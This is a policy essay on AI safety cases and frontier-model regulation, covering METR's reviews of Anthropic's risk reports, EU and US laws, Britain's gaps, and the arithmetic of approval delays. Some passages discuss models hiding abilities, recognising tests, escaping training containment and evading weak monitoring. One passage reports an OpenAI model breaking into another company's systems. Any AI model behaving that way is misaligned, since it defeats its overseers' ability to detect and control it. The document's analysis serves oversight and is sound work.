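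Supporters of AI safety cases often cite their use in nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York reply that these precedents only help if AI researchers adopt those industries' practices. They think researchers have so far taken the name and the diagrams but left out much of the method.

Their main complaint is about timing. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Most published work on AI safety cases instead concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, with the developer testing the model, finding no unacceptable behaviour and arguing that it is safe. Feakins and his co-authors compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but the argument for its safety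 also rests on design decisions made years earlier to reduce the chance of harm.

Under this proposal, developers would keep a log of hazards from the beginning, record what they did about each one, and name a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For biological weapons, the log might begin with dangerous material in the training data. The developer cannot remove all of it, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another kind of safety training, and the named person then accepts or rejects the risk that remains. A reviewer could follow these decisions in order, including those made before there was a model to test.

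Some of their other objections are about craft:

- In the cyberattack template, Goemans and colleagues support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack directly with evidence, and omit the argument that should connect the two.
- One influential proposal would turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, although the method is valued in other industries for its flexibility.
- The same proposal would have regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although their inventors meant them as a replacement.
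- Some AI researchers suggest that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models. The York group thinks a more capable model makes the organisation around it more important.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had raised a similar worry, that writing a safety case would put researchers in the mindset of arguing for safety when they should be collecting evidence. The York group answers that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod team was supposed to do it too, so there is no guarantee that developers will follow it.

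The complaint about timing is convincing, and OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it, since they apply before and during training. The comparison with aircraft engines is less convincing. An engineer knows from physics and long experience why a thicker casing contains a broken blade. A developer usually has to test the finished model to learn whether a change in training made it safer, so a record of careful decisions is less useful than it would be for an engine. The York group accepts that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not transfer to AI, and that the field lacks the standards from which other industries derive their requirements. Even if AI researchers copied established practice faithfully, nobody has measured well how that practice affects accidents.

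### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are meant as an alternative to safety cases, but they are the closest thing so far to a published safety case with an outside reviewer. METR has reviewed several of them. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions and agreed that the risk was low.

The next reviews were more critical. METR (2026) doubted that the alignment tests in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough to detect the problems they were meant to find. Anthropic sent a revised version three weeks after the first, and METR reviewed that as well. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judges that the evidence in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR again reviewed a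 revised text, and it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. This resembles the exchange of questions and answers offshore, except that METR has no power to refuse a report.

Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. During those months, any argument that relied on the classifiers described a safeguard that was partly missing, the same kind of mismatch that HSE's inspectors had found on platforms.

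Anthropic acknowledged that its argument could be wrong if models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they get larger. It also included a review of the assessment by its own AI model, Claude. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but a model is a poor independent judge of whether models like it are secretly misaligned.

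Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

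The reviewers agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for it. The reason they accepted was an inability argument, that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, and this will stop holding as models become more capable. The methods that should replace it might also rate a dangerous model as low risk. Someone who knew only that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was low would miss both problems.

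The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic had redacted some examples from the public version of the report, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

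METR had much more access for two further reviews on 5 November. For its review of the risk report's section on automated research, it received the private version of the report and extensive internal data, and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. Its companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

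That is a reasonable justification, since publishing how to speed up AI progress could increase the risk, but outsiders still cannot check the estimate. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell how much to take on trust.

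More access alone will not fix this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies before there is much to verify. The companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An HSE specialist can compare a wall with what engineers know about explosions, but METR's reviewers have to work out what good evidence would look like while they judge the evidence.

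Who can order a review also matters. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. An offshore operator cannot skip review, because it needs HSE's acceptance before it can start production.

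## Choosing between tiers and safety cases, or combining them

The Health and Safety Executive can keep an oil platform shut until its safety case is good enough. A government that wants similar power over frontier models has to decide whether to require safety cases or write specific rules instead. Buhl and colleagues compare the two and prefer safety cases for the riskiest systems, supplemented by specific rules in some areas. Most of their comparison also applies to tiers, because the duties in a tier are usually specific rules.

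### What a regulator gains and loses

A government worried that models will escape during training could pass a rule that frontier training must run without an internet connection, or it could require a safety case showing that a model in training cannot reach outside systems.

With the rule, the developer's lawyers know before training starts whether the company complies, and inspectors should apply it the same way at every company. Anyone can read the rule and complain if officials fail to enforce it. With the safety case, the developer learns whether it has done enough only when the reviewer decides, and two reviewers may disagree. The safety case may also be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the regulator was too lenient. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions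 or let auditors check their work.

The rule does worse when something unexpected happens. A model might get out through an engineer's laptop, which the rule doesn't cover, so the developer would have no legal reason to block that route. Someone might also invent a safe way to give models internet access, and the rule would forbid it. A developer writing a safety case has to address the laptop and can argue that the invention is safe. Safety cases also make the developer responsible for finding good safeguards, and it usually has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

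Officials spend most of their effort on a rule when they write and update it, and checking compliance afterwards takes little work. A safety case regime is easier to set up, but every case needs its own review. Complying with a rule usually costs developers less than making a safety case, unless the rule is a bad one. For example, a ban on internet access that also covered small, harmless models would make their developers pay for isolation that protects nobody.

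Companies can game both methods. A developer could obey the internet rule by downloading a fresh copy of half the web every hour, and a weak safety case will sometimes get past a tired reviewer. Industry can also capture both. Lobbyists can concentrate on the moment when officials write a rule, while the judgement involved in reviewing safety cases leaves more room to do a company a favour. Reviewers who never have to work out good practice themselves may also come to depend on the industry for their knowledge. Buhl and colleagues leave open which method is more vulnerable to gaming or to capture. Britain dealt with a related problem in offshore oil by taking responsibility for safety away from the department that promoted production. The three main bills in Congress would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

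### Whether the conditions for safety cases hold

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions under which safety cases are the better choice. In 2024 they thought most of these conditions probably held for frontier AI.

One condition is that nobody can confidently write down which actions make a system safe. This still holds for much of the field. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that some risks now appear during development rather than after release. But the condition no longer holds for some containment measures. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a regulator could require both practices now. No one could write equivalent rules for alignment, which is less developed.

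Safety cases are also hard to review when experts do not know what makes a model safe, because the reviewer does not know either. METR's reviewers had this difficulty with Anthropic's reports. A safety case lets the regulator postpone the question of what works, but somebody still has to answer it before approving the model.

Another condition is that rules are slow to change. The EU took about eight months to postpone duties it had already passed, even with a rushed procedure. Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy and four revisions to it between February and July 2026. Some of those changes were controversial, so faster change is not always better, but a law written at the EU's pace would have described safeguards the company had already replaced.

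The argument for safety cases also assumes that developers know much more than regulators do. That gap has probably grown since 2024, because companies now use powerful models internally before anyone outside sees them. METR could estimate how much Anthropic's research had accelerated only because the company gave it internal data. The gap is a good reason to make developers explain why their models are safe, but also a reason to distrust their explanations, since they can choose what to show. A safety case regime therefore needs a legal right of access to models and records.

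High risk is the condition that has changed most. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues called high risk only "possible", because experts disagreed about the danger. Since then OpenAI has placed one model at its Critical level for cyberattacks, and a different OpenAI model has broken into another company's systems. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one.

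Safety cases also work better when they cover few developers, because the regulator can then review each case promptly and thoroughly. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, but many more can build what was a frontier model two years ago, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover all of them. Buhl and colleagues propose that regulators use safety cases to find out which practices work, then turn those practices into rules for later systems with similar capabilities. This would keep the caseload small, but the rules for older capabilities would have to stay strict, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

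Finally, developers have to be able to pay for safety cases. Companies that spend billions of dollars on chips can afford a team to write them. Qualified reviewers are probably scarcer than money, and a company cannot hire more of them for its regulator.

### Moving from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for AI law as a whole. Governments would begin with broad principles, closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build their own expertise, and write more specific rules as they learn. Some requirements could be rules from the start. Schuett and colleagues worry that rules can lead to "box-ticking", where a company meets the listed requirements and stops thinking about safety, but they expect rules to become more useful as knowledge becomes more settled.

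For containment, this might begin with a duty to isolate models in training from outside systems. Each company would explain its own method. After a few years, the regulator might notice that every company with a good record could halt its models within a minute, and make that a rule. The safety case would then need to cover only the parts of containment that were still unsettled.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that someone who rejects them might want more rules sooner. Several of these assumptions match the conditions above. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, so they want close supervision along with the principles. Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, which supports this assumption.

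The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. This is true in most industries, because an engineer who could never design a whole platform can still spot a weak wall. In AI, the two tasks may be about equally hard. If so, a government that starts with principles would need to hire good reviewers almost immediately. Without them, companies would in effect regulate themselves, only with more paperwork to complete.

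Offshore oil regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules to broad goals, even though engineers in 1990 understood platforms far better than anyone understands language models today. One reason is that platforms differ. A good rule about valves did not help an operator decide where people on its own platform should shelter. So for rules to work, the systems may need to be similar as well as well understood. If each generation of AI models keeps behaving in new ways, the move to rules could be slower than Schuett and colleagues expect.

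### Putting a price on mistakes

A simple formula helps with the choice:

total cost = cost of review + harm from dangerous systems wrongly cleared + loss from safe systems wrongly blocked

In a hypothetical example, a regulator oversees a thousand similar tools that rank job applicants and five new frontier models. It could review each group with a checklist attached to a tier, or with safety cases.

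| Assumption | 1,000 hiring tools | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist review, per system | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Safety case review, per system | $1 million | $40 million |
| Chance that a system is dangerous | 2% | 10% |
| Harm from each dangerous system cleared | $2 million | $20 billion |
| Loss from each safe system blocked | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Dangerous systems that a checklist misses | 30% | 40% |
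| Dangerous systems that a safety case misses | 10% | 15% |
| Safe systems that a checklist blocks | 5% | 20% |
| Safe systems that a safety case blocks | 2% | 10% |

For the frontier models under a checklist, the expected harm is

5 × 10% × 40% × $20 billion = $4 billion

The other results follow in the same way, in millions of dollars:

| Method | Review | Harm | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
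| Hiring tools, checklist | 20 | 12 | 24.5 | 56.5 |
| Hiring tools, safety cases | 1,000 | 4 | 9.8 | 1,013.8 |
| Frontier models, checklist | 5 | 4,000 | 900 | 4,905 |
| Frontier models, safety cases | 200 | 1,500 | 450 | 2,150 |

Safety cases lead to fewer mistakes in both groups, but for the hiring tools the regulator and developers spend almost a billion dollars to avoid about $23 million of harm and loss. A safety case for a hiring tool would be worth writing only if it cost less than about $43,000, while one for a frontier model would be worth almost any realistic price because a single mistake costs so much.

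The cheapest arrangement uses a checklist for the hiring tools and safety cases for the frontier models, at about $2.2 billion in total, but it requires someone to sort the systems. Mistakenly requiring a safety case for one hiring tool wastes slightly less than $1 million, while letting one frontier model through with only a checklist adds about $550 million in expected cost. A filter like the EU's compute threshold should therefore err toward catching too many models rather than too few.

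The weakest assumption in the table is that safety cases miss fewer dangerous models, since nobody has measured this. If both methods blocked 20% of safe frontier models, safety cases would only need to miss fewer than 38% of dangerous ones, compared with the checklist's 40%, to justify their extra cost. But confirmation bias could make them worse than a checklist. If persuasive documents led reviewers to clear 60% of dangerous models, safety cases would cost about $6.7 billion and the checklist would be the better choice.

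### The EU's code of practice

The EU already combines the two methods for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can sign the voluntary safety and security chapter of its code of practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

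The duties apply to models classed as posing systemic risk, usually because of their training compute. The provider must write a safety framework with its own risk tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements to the model.

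When the provider releases the model, it sends the AI Office a "model report", which is close to a safety case. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. Independent outside evaluators should normally test the model too. The provider can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search found nobody qualified.

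A provider can release a model without the AI Office approving the report. The Commission can later demand changes, restrict the model or order it off the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider therefore chooses its tiers, writes the argument and decides whether to release. This leaves the Commission in a weak position if thousands of people have already downloaded the model, because it cannot recall their copies.

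### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test is a crude check that a company can afford to comply, and it leaves out a small company with a dangerous model.

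A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident). It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

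The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, require a full argument that the model is safe, or let any official stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as making a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking a promise in the framework. These penalties make voluntary policies more binding, but they may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break. The law's effect depends largely on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

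New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest state law came to a duty that developers could meet with a safety case. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's. The Illinois law has much the same provisions.

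### Federal proposals

The federal proposals differ from the state laws mainly in that they would let officials refuse approval. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, is the closest of the three to the offshore regime. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although its regulator could block a model.

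The difference between requiring approval and letting officials block a release matters most when the evidence is unclear. While people argue about an ambiguous test, a model stays unreleased if the developer needs approval, but comes out if officials have to find a reason to block it. Anthropic spent more than nine months without clear evidence on whether its models could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the legal default could easily decide whether a real model is released.

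The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability could complement safety cases because, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, a court could use a developer's safety case to judge whether it had been negligent. But the company's lawyers may then remove every doubt from the safety case, and those doubts are what a reviewer most needs to see.

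Senator Mark Kelly's plan relies more heavily on tiers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the government's hazard scale first, because without common standards examiners have nothing to enforce and courts have less to go on when they assign liability. Kelly models the examiners on those who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and points out that the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons factories to watch the work. Resident examiners would narrow the knowledge gap between companies and regulators whether the law used tiers or safety cases. But they might also grow too close to the people they work beside, a familiar problem in bank supervision.

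Some companies also want stronger rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release, in addition to the developer's own tests and independent assessment. Outside scrutiny would increase with risk. Microsoft also wants a discussion about whether to make the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Doing so would create a tier in which no safety case would be enough for approval.

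Officials with access to classified information about weapons can run tests that a company cannot, but someone still has to explain what the results mean. In the strongest of these designs, the government would test the model and the developer would use the results to argue that the model is safe.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain invented much of the safety case method and has one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI, but it has no law on the safety of frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the report on 18 November.

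Britain lacks several things that a safety case regime would need. It has no definition of acceptable harm, so a developer would have no set standard to argue that its model meets. Officials have no legal right of access to models, and nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently. Developers do not have to show that a model is safe before release or report incidents afterwards. The government also has no power to restrict or halt deployment, even if a reviewer found a fatal flaw.

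The AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

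The committee suggests combining targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty on developers is outcome-based, and safety cases would be a natural way to show compliance with it. The committee also treats irreversible release as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. This fits the cost formula, because a mistake with a downloadable model keeps causing harm after someone notices it.

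Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could bar a company from selling a model in Britain, but not from training it in Texas. The regulator would also struggle to keep out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee therefore asks for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention during its 2027 G20 presidency.

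The government has moved part of the way. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior members of Parliament that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Liam Byrne writes that the prime minister took up many of the principles in the November report. Byrne's reading is a favourable one, as he chairs the committee that wrote the report.

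Human control is a reasonable objective, but a developer could not yet write a safety case for it. Someone would first have to decide whether a company still has control if its staff can stop a model within a minute but cannot follow most of what it does in that time. The AI Security Institute plans to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements itself. This approach moves from principles to rules, but no law requires anyone to begin.

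### Limits that every lab would share

On the same day as Burnham's appearance, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

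This combines a tier with something like a safety case. A measured level of ability triggers the duty, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. This approach could also weaken the argument that a careful developer who stops alone only lets a careless one take the lead, because every company would face the same limit.

The hard part is choosing the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

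perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is a single number that a developer can calculate with little compute and track throughout training. It also reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a count of training compute leaves out.

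Next-token prediction is an odd way to compare models with people, though. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. So models passed humans on this measure years before they could do most of the work that people now worry about.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The objection seems right, because a model can learn to use tools, check its work and carry on with a task for days without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different risks but would face the same requirements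 under the agreement.

Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 80% each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. A developer could flatten the model's probabilities so that the right token gets 50%, which raises the perplexity to 2. The right token would still be the most likely one, so the model's answers could stay the same while it appeared much further from the limit. Inspectors could forbid this trick, but they would need access to the model to catch it, and they would still have to look for other tricks.

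Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. This could make matters worse, since OpenAI considers frontier reinforcement learning risky enough to call for structured safety documents before each run.

A broader set of tests would be harder to game, and companies could add new ones as models improved. But it would also bring back disputes over which tests to include and how much each should count, which a single number was supposed to avoid. Even with a good measure, the companies would need to agree on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. If each company judged its own safeguards, a limit would stop only those companies that were already willing to stop.

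## How approval steps turn into delay

A company that has to prove its safeguards are adequate loses time only if doing so delays work that would otherwise have gone ahead. If a model needs another month of training anyway, a three-week review during that month causes no delay. Judging whether process slows a company down requires knowing which work waited, who required the wait, and what everyone else could do in the meantime.

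### What waits, and who requires it

Process can slow four activities, and the company loses something different in each case.

| Activity | Possible hold-up | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | A researcher waits for permission to use a dataset | A little time, but perhaps hundreds of times a year |
| Training runs | Leaders want better evidence of containment before a run continues | Time on this model and probably on later ones |
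| Internal use | Security staff have not yet cleared a model for the company's engineers | The help the model would have given them |
| Public release | Testers are still attacking the safeguards of a finished model | Revenue and customers, while research continues |

Delays to experiments are the easiest to overlook, because they don't show up as a missed launch date. If each experiment takes five working days and approval adds one more, a team that runs one experiment at a time will finish about 43 a year instead of 52.

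A company may have to wait because of the law, its own safety policy, or the need to get several divisions to agree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* helps separate the first two. It covers the company's legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in places and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. When OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, it acted on its own judgement about safeguards, so repealing a law would probably not have prevented those weeks of delay.

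EU and California law let a developer release a frontier model without official approval, so the paperwork they require delays a release only if the company cannot finish it in time. Governments can also interrupt a model after release. Anthropic's notices show that it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their launch in June 2026 and later restored it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a brief news summary, links the suspension to US export controls. It adds that Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, which send risky-looking requests to an older model and sometimes catch ordinary debugging. Customers lost time, but not because of a safety review before launch.

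Coordination between divisions has little to do with catastrophic risk. A company releasing an assistant that reads people's e-mail might need agreement from its e-mail team, privacy lawyers and advertising department, even if everyone thinks the underlying model is harmless. A company with many established products, such as Google, has more of these teams to consult than a start-up, and would still have to consult them if it abolished its safety policy.

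### Vetoes, queues and repeated work

A few simple calculations show how reasonable steps can add up to a long delay, wherever the process comes from. All the reviewer figures are invented.

Suppose ten reviewers can each veto a proposal, and each approves 95% of sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share of sound proposals that gets through is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

If ten reviewers must all approve a proposal, and each independently approves 95% of sound proposals, the company turns down about four sound proposals in ten. To pass 95% of them overall, each reviewer would have to approve about 99.5%. Fewer sound proposals are rejected if the reviewers tend to object to the same ones, and a team usually revises a rejected proposal and tries again. If each new attempt takes three weeks and has the same 60% chance of approval, rejections add about two weeks to the average sound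 proposal.

The delay also depends on whether reviews run one after another or at the same time. Five two-week reviews take ten weeks in sequence but only two in parallel. With parallel review, though, the company has to wait for the slowest reviewer. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of finishing within two weeks, all five will do so only about a third of the time. Reviewers also waste some effort on proposals that a colleague is about to reject.

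Often most of the delay comes before anyone starts to read. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. At 80% the wait is 4 review times, and at 95% it is 19. For a review that takes two working days, that is the difference between 8 days and 38. The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer with little spare time can hardly ever catch up after a busy week.

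A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the 38-day wait to little more than half a day. Each reviewer would then be free slightly more than half the time, which a manager might mistake for waste. An approval process can therefore be slow because the company spends too little on it. The formula overstates the delay for a flagship model, which would probably go to the front of the queue, but everything behind it would then wait longer.

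Evidence also expires. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. Suppose a model changes at random, on average every m weeks, and every change restarts a review that needs T weeks. The expected time to finish is

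m × (e<sup>T/m</sup> − 1)

If changes arrive at random, once every four weeks on average, and each one restarts the review, a two-week review takes about 2.6 weeks on average and a ten-week review takes about 45. A sensible team would instead freeze the model during the longer review and lose ten weeks of improvements. Real changes also seldom invalidate all the evidence, but the calculation shows why running reviews one after another can take much longer than the sum of their lengths.

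### What the extra approvals achieve

These calculations count only the sound proposals that a company loses or delays. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz examined both kinds of mistake reviewers make, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. They compared a "hierarchy", in which a project needs approval at each level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one of several people can approve it.

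Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two such reviewers must both approve, 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad ones get through. If approval from either is enough, the figures are 96% and 51%. The company can therefore use a second, equally accurate reviewer either to stop more bad projects or to save more good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and asked how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given that each evaluation uses resources. With the same reviewers, a majority vote among three passes about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones, which is more of the good and fewer of the bad than a single reviewer passes.

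The best rule depends on how large a loss each kind of mistake causes. The table uses a hypothetical set of 90 good projects and 10 bad ones, where each good launch is a gain of 1. The last two columns show the net gain when a bad launch is a loss of 5 or 20, leaving out the cost of the reviews.

| Approval needed from | Good launches | Bad launches | Net gain, bad launch costs 5 | Net gain, bad launch costs 20 |
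|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72.0 | 3.0 | 57.0 | 12.0 |
| Both of two | 57.6 | 0.9 | 53.1 | 39.6 |
| Either of two | 86.4 | 5.1 | 60.9 | −15.6 |
| Two of three | 80.6 | 2.2 | 69.8 | 37.4 |

Adding a second approval loses 14.4 good launches and prevents 2.1 bad ones, so it is worthwhile when a bad launch does more harm than about seven good launches do good. A new button in a chat window will rarely do that much harm, but a downloadable model that helps people make weapons could do far more, so a company should accept losing many good launches to avoid releasing one.

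The model overstates the harm from vetoes because it treats a rejected project as lost. An AI company can usually fix a rejected system and release it a few weeks later. The model also overstates the benefit of a second approval, because it assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If the second reviewer reads the same summary as the first and always agrees, 30% of bad projects still get through and the second review only adds delay. A second approval is worth more if the reviewer has different evidence or expertise.

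The same arithmetic applies across companies. If four developers each consider the same dangerous release, and each requires two approvals that stop 91% of bad projects, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.91<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.31

That is about as bad as having one reviewer for the whole industry. A careful company bears the full delay from its own vetoes but can prevent only its own mistakes. This is a reason to put the most important vetoes into law.

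### How far behind a delay leaves a company

To compare a delay with the gaps between rivals, it helps to have a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so

three months ≈ 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points

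By the same conversion, doing the five reviews in parallel instead of in sequence would save about 2 points. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, which would come to about half a point even if all its progress had stopped.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress at the trend rate. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra gradually on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. The frontier would normally have risen about 2.6 points in those 67 days, so the later release date accounts for roughly half of the gap. The lead was also brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index before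 the end of November.

A three-month delay is therefore long enough to change which company leads, though it is also close to the smallest difference the index can measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, is about six points wide. The ranking also depends on the field. In Lee's comparison, Astra led overall but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

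Customers may not notice a difference of a few points on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The conversion from delay to points also means something different for each of the four activities. If a company holds back a finished model for three months, the model's score stays the same. The company looks 3.5 points worse to customers during the wait, but its researchers can carry on, and the next model may arrive on time. If the company stops training for three months, it may release every later model three months late. Holding a model back from internal use falls in between. If the model would have made research 20% faster, the company loses about 0.6 months of progress, or 0.7 points,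 by keeping it from staff for three months.

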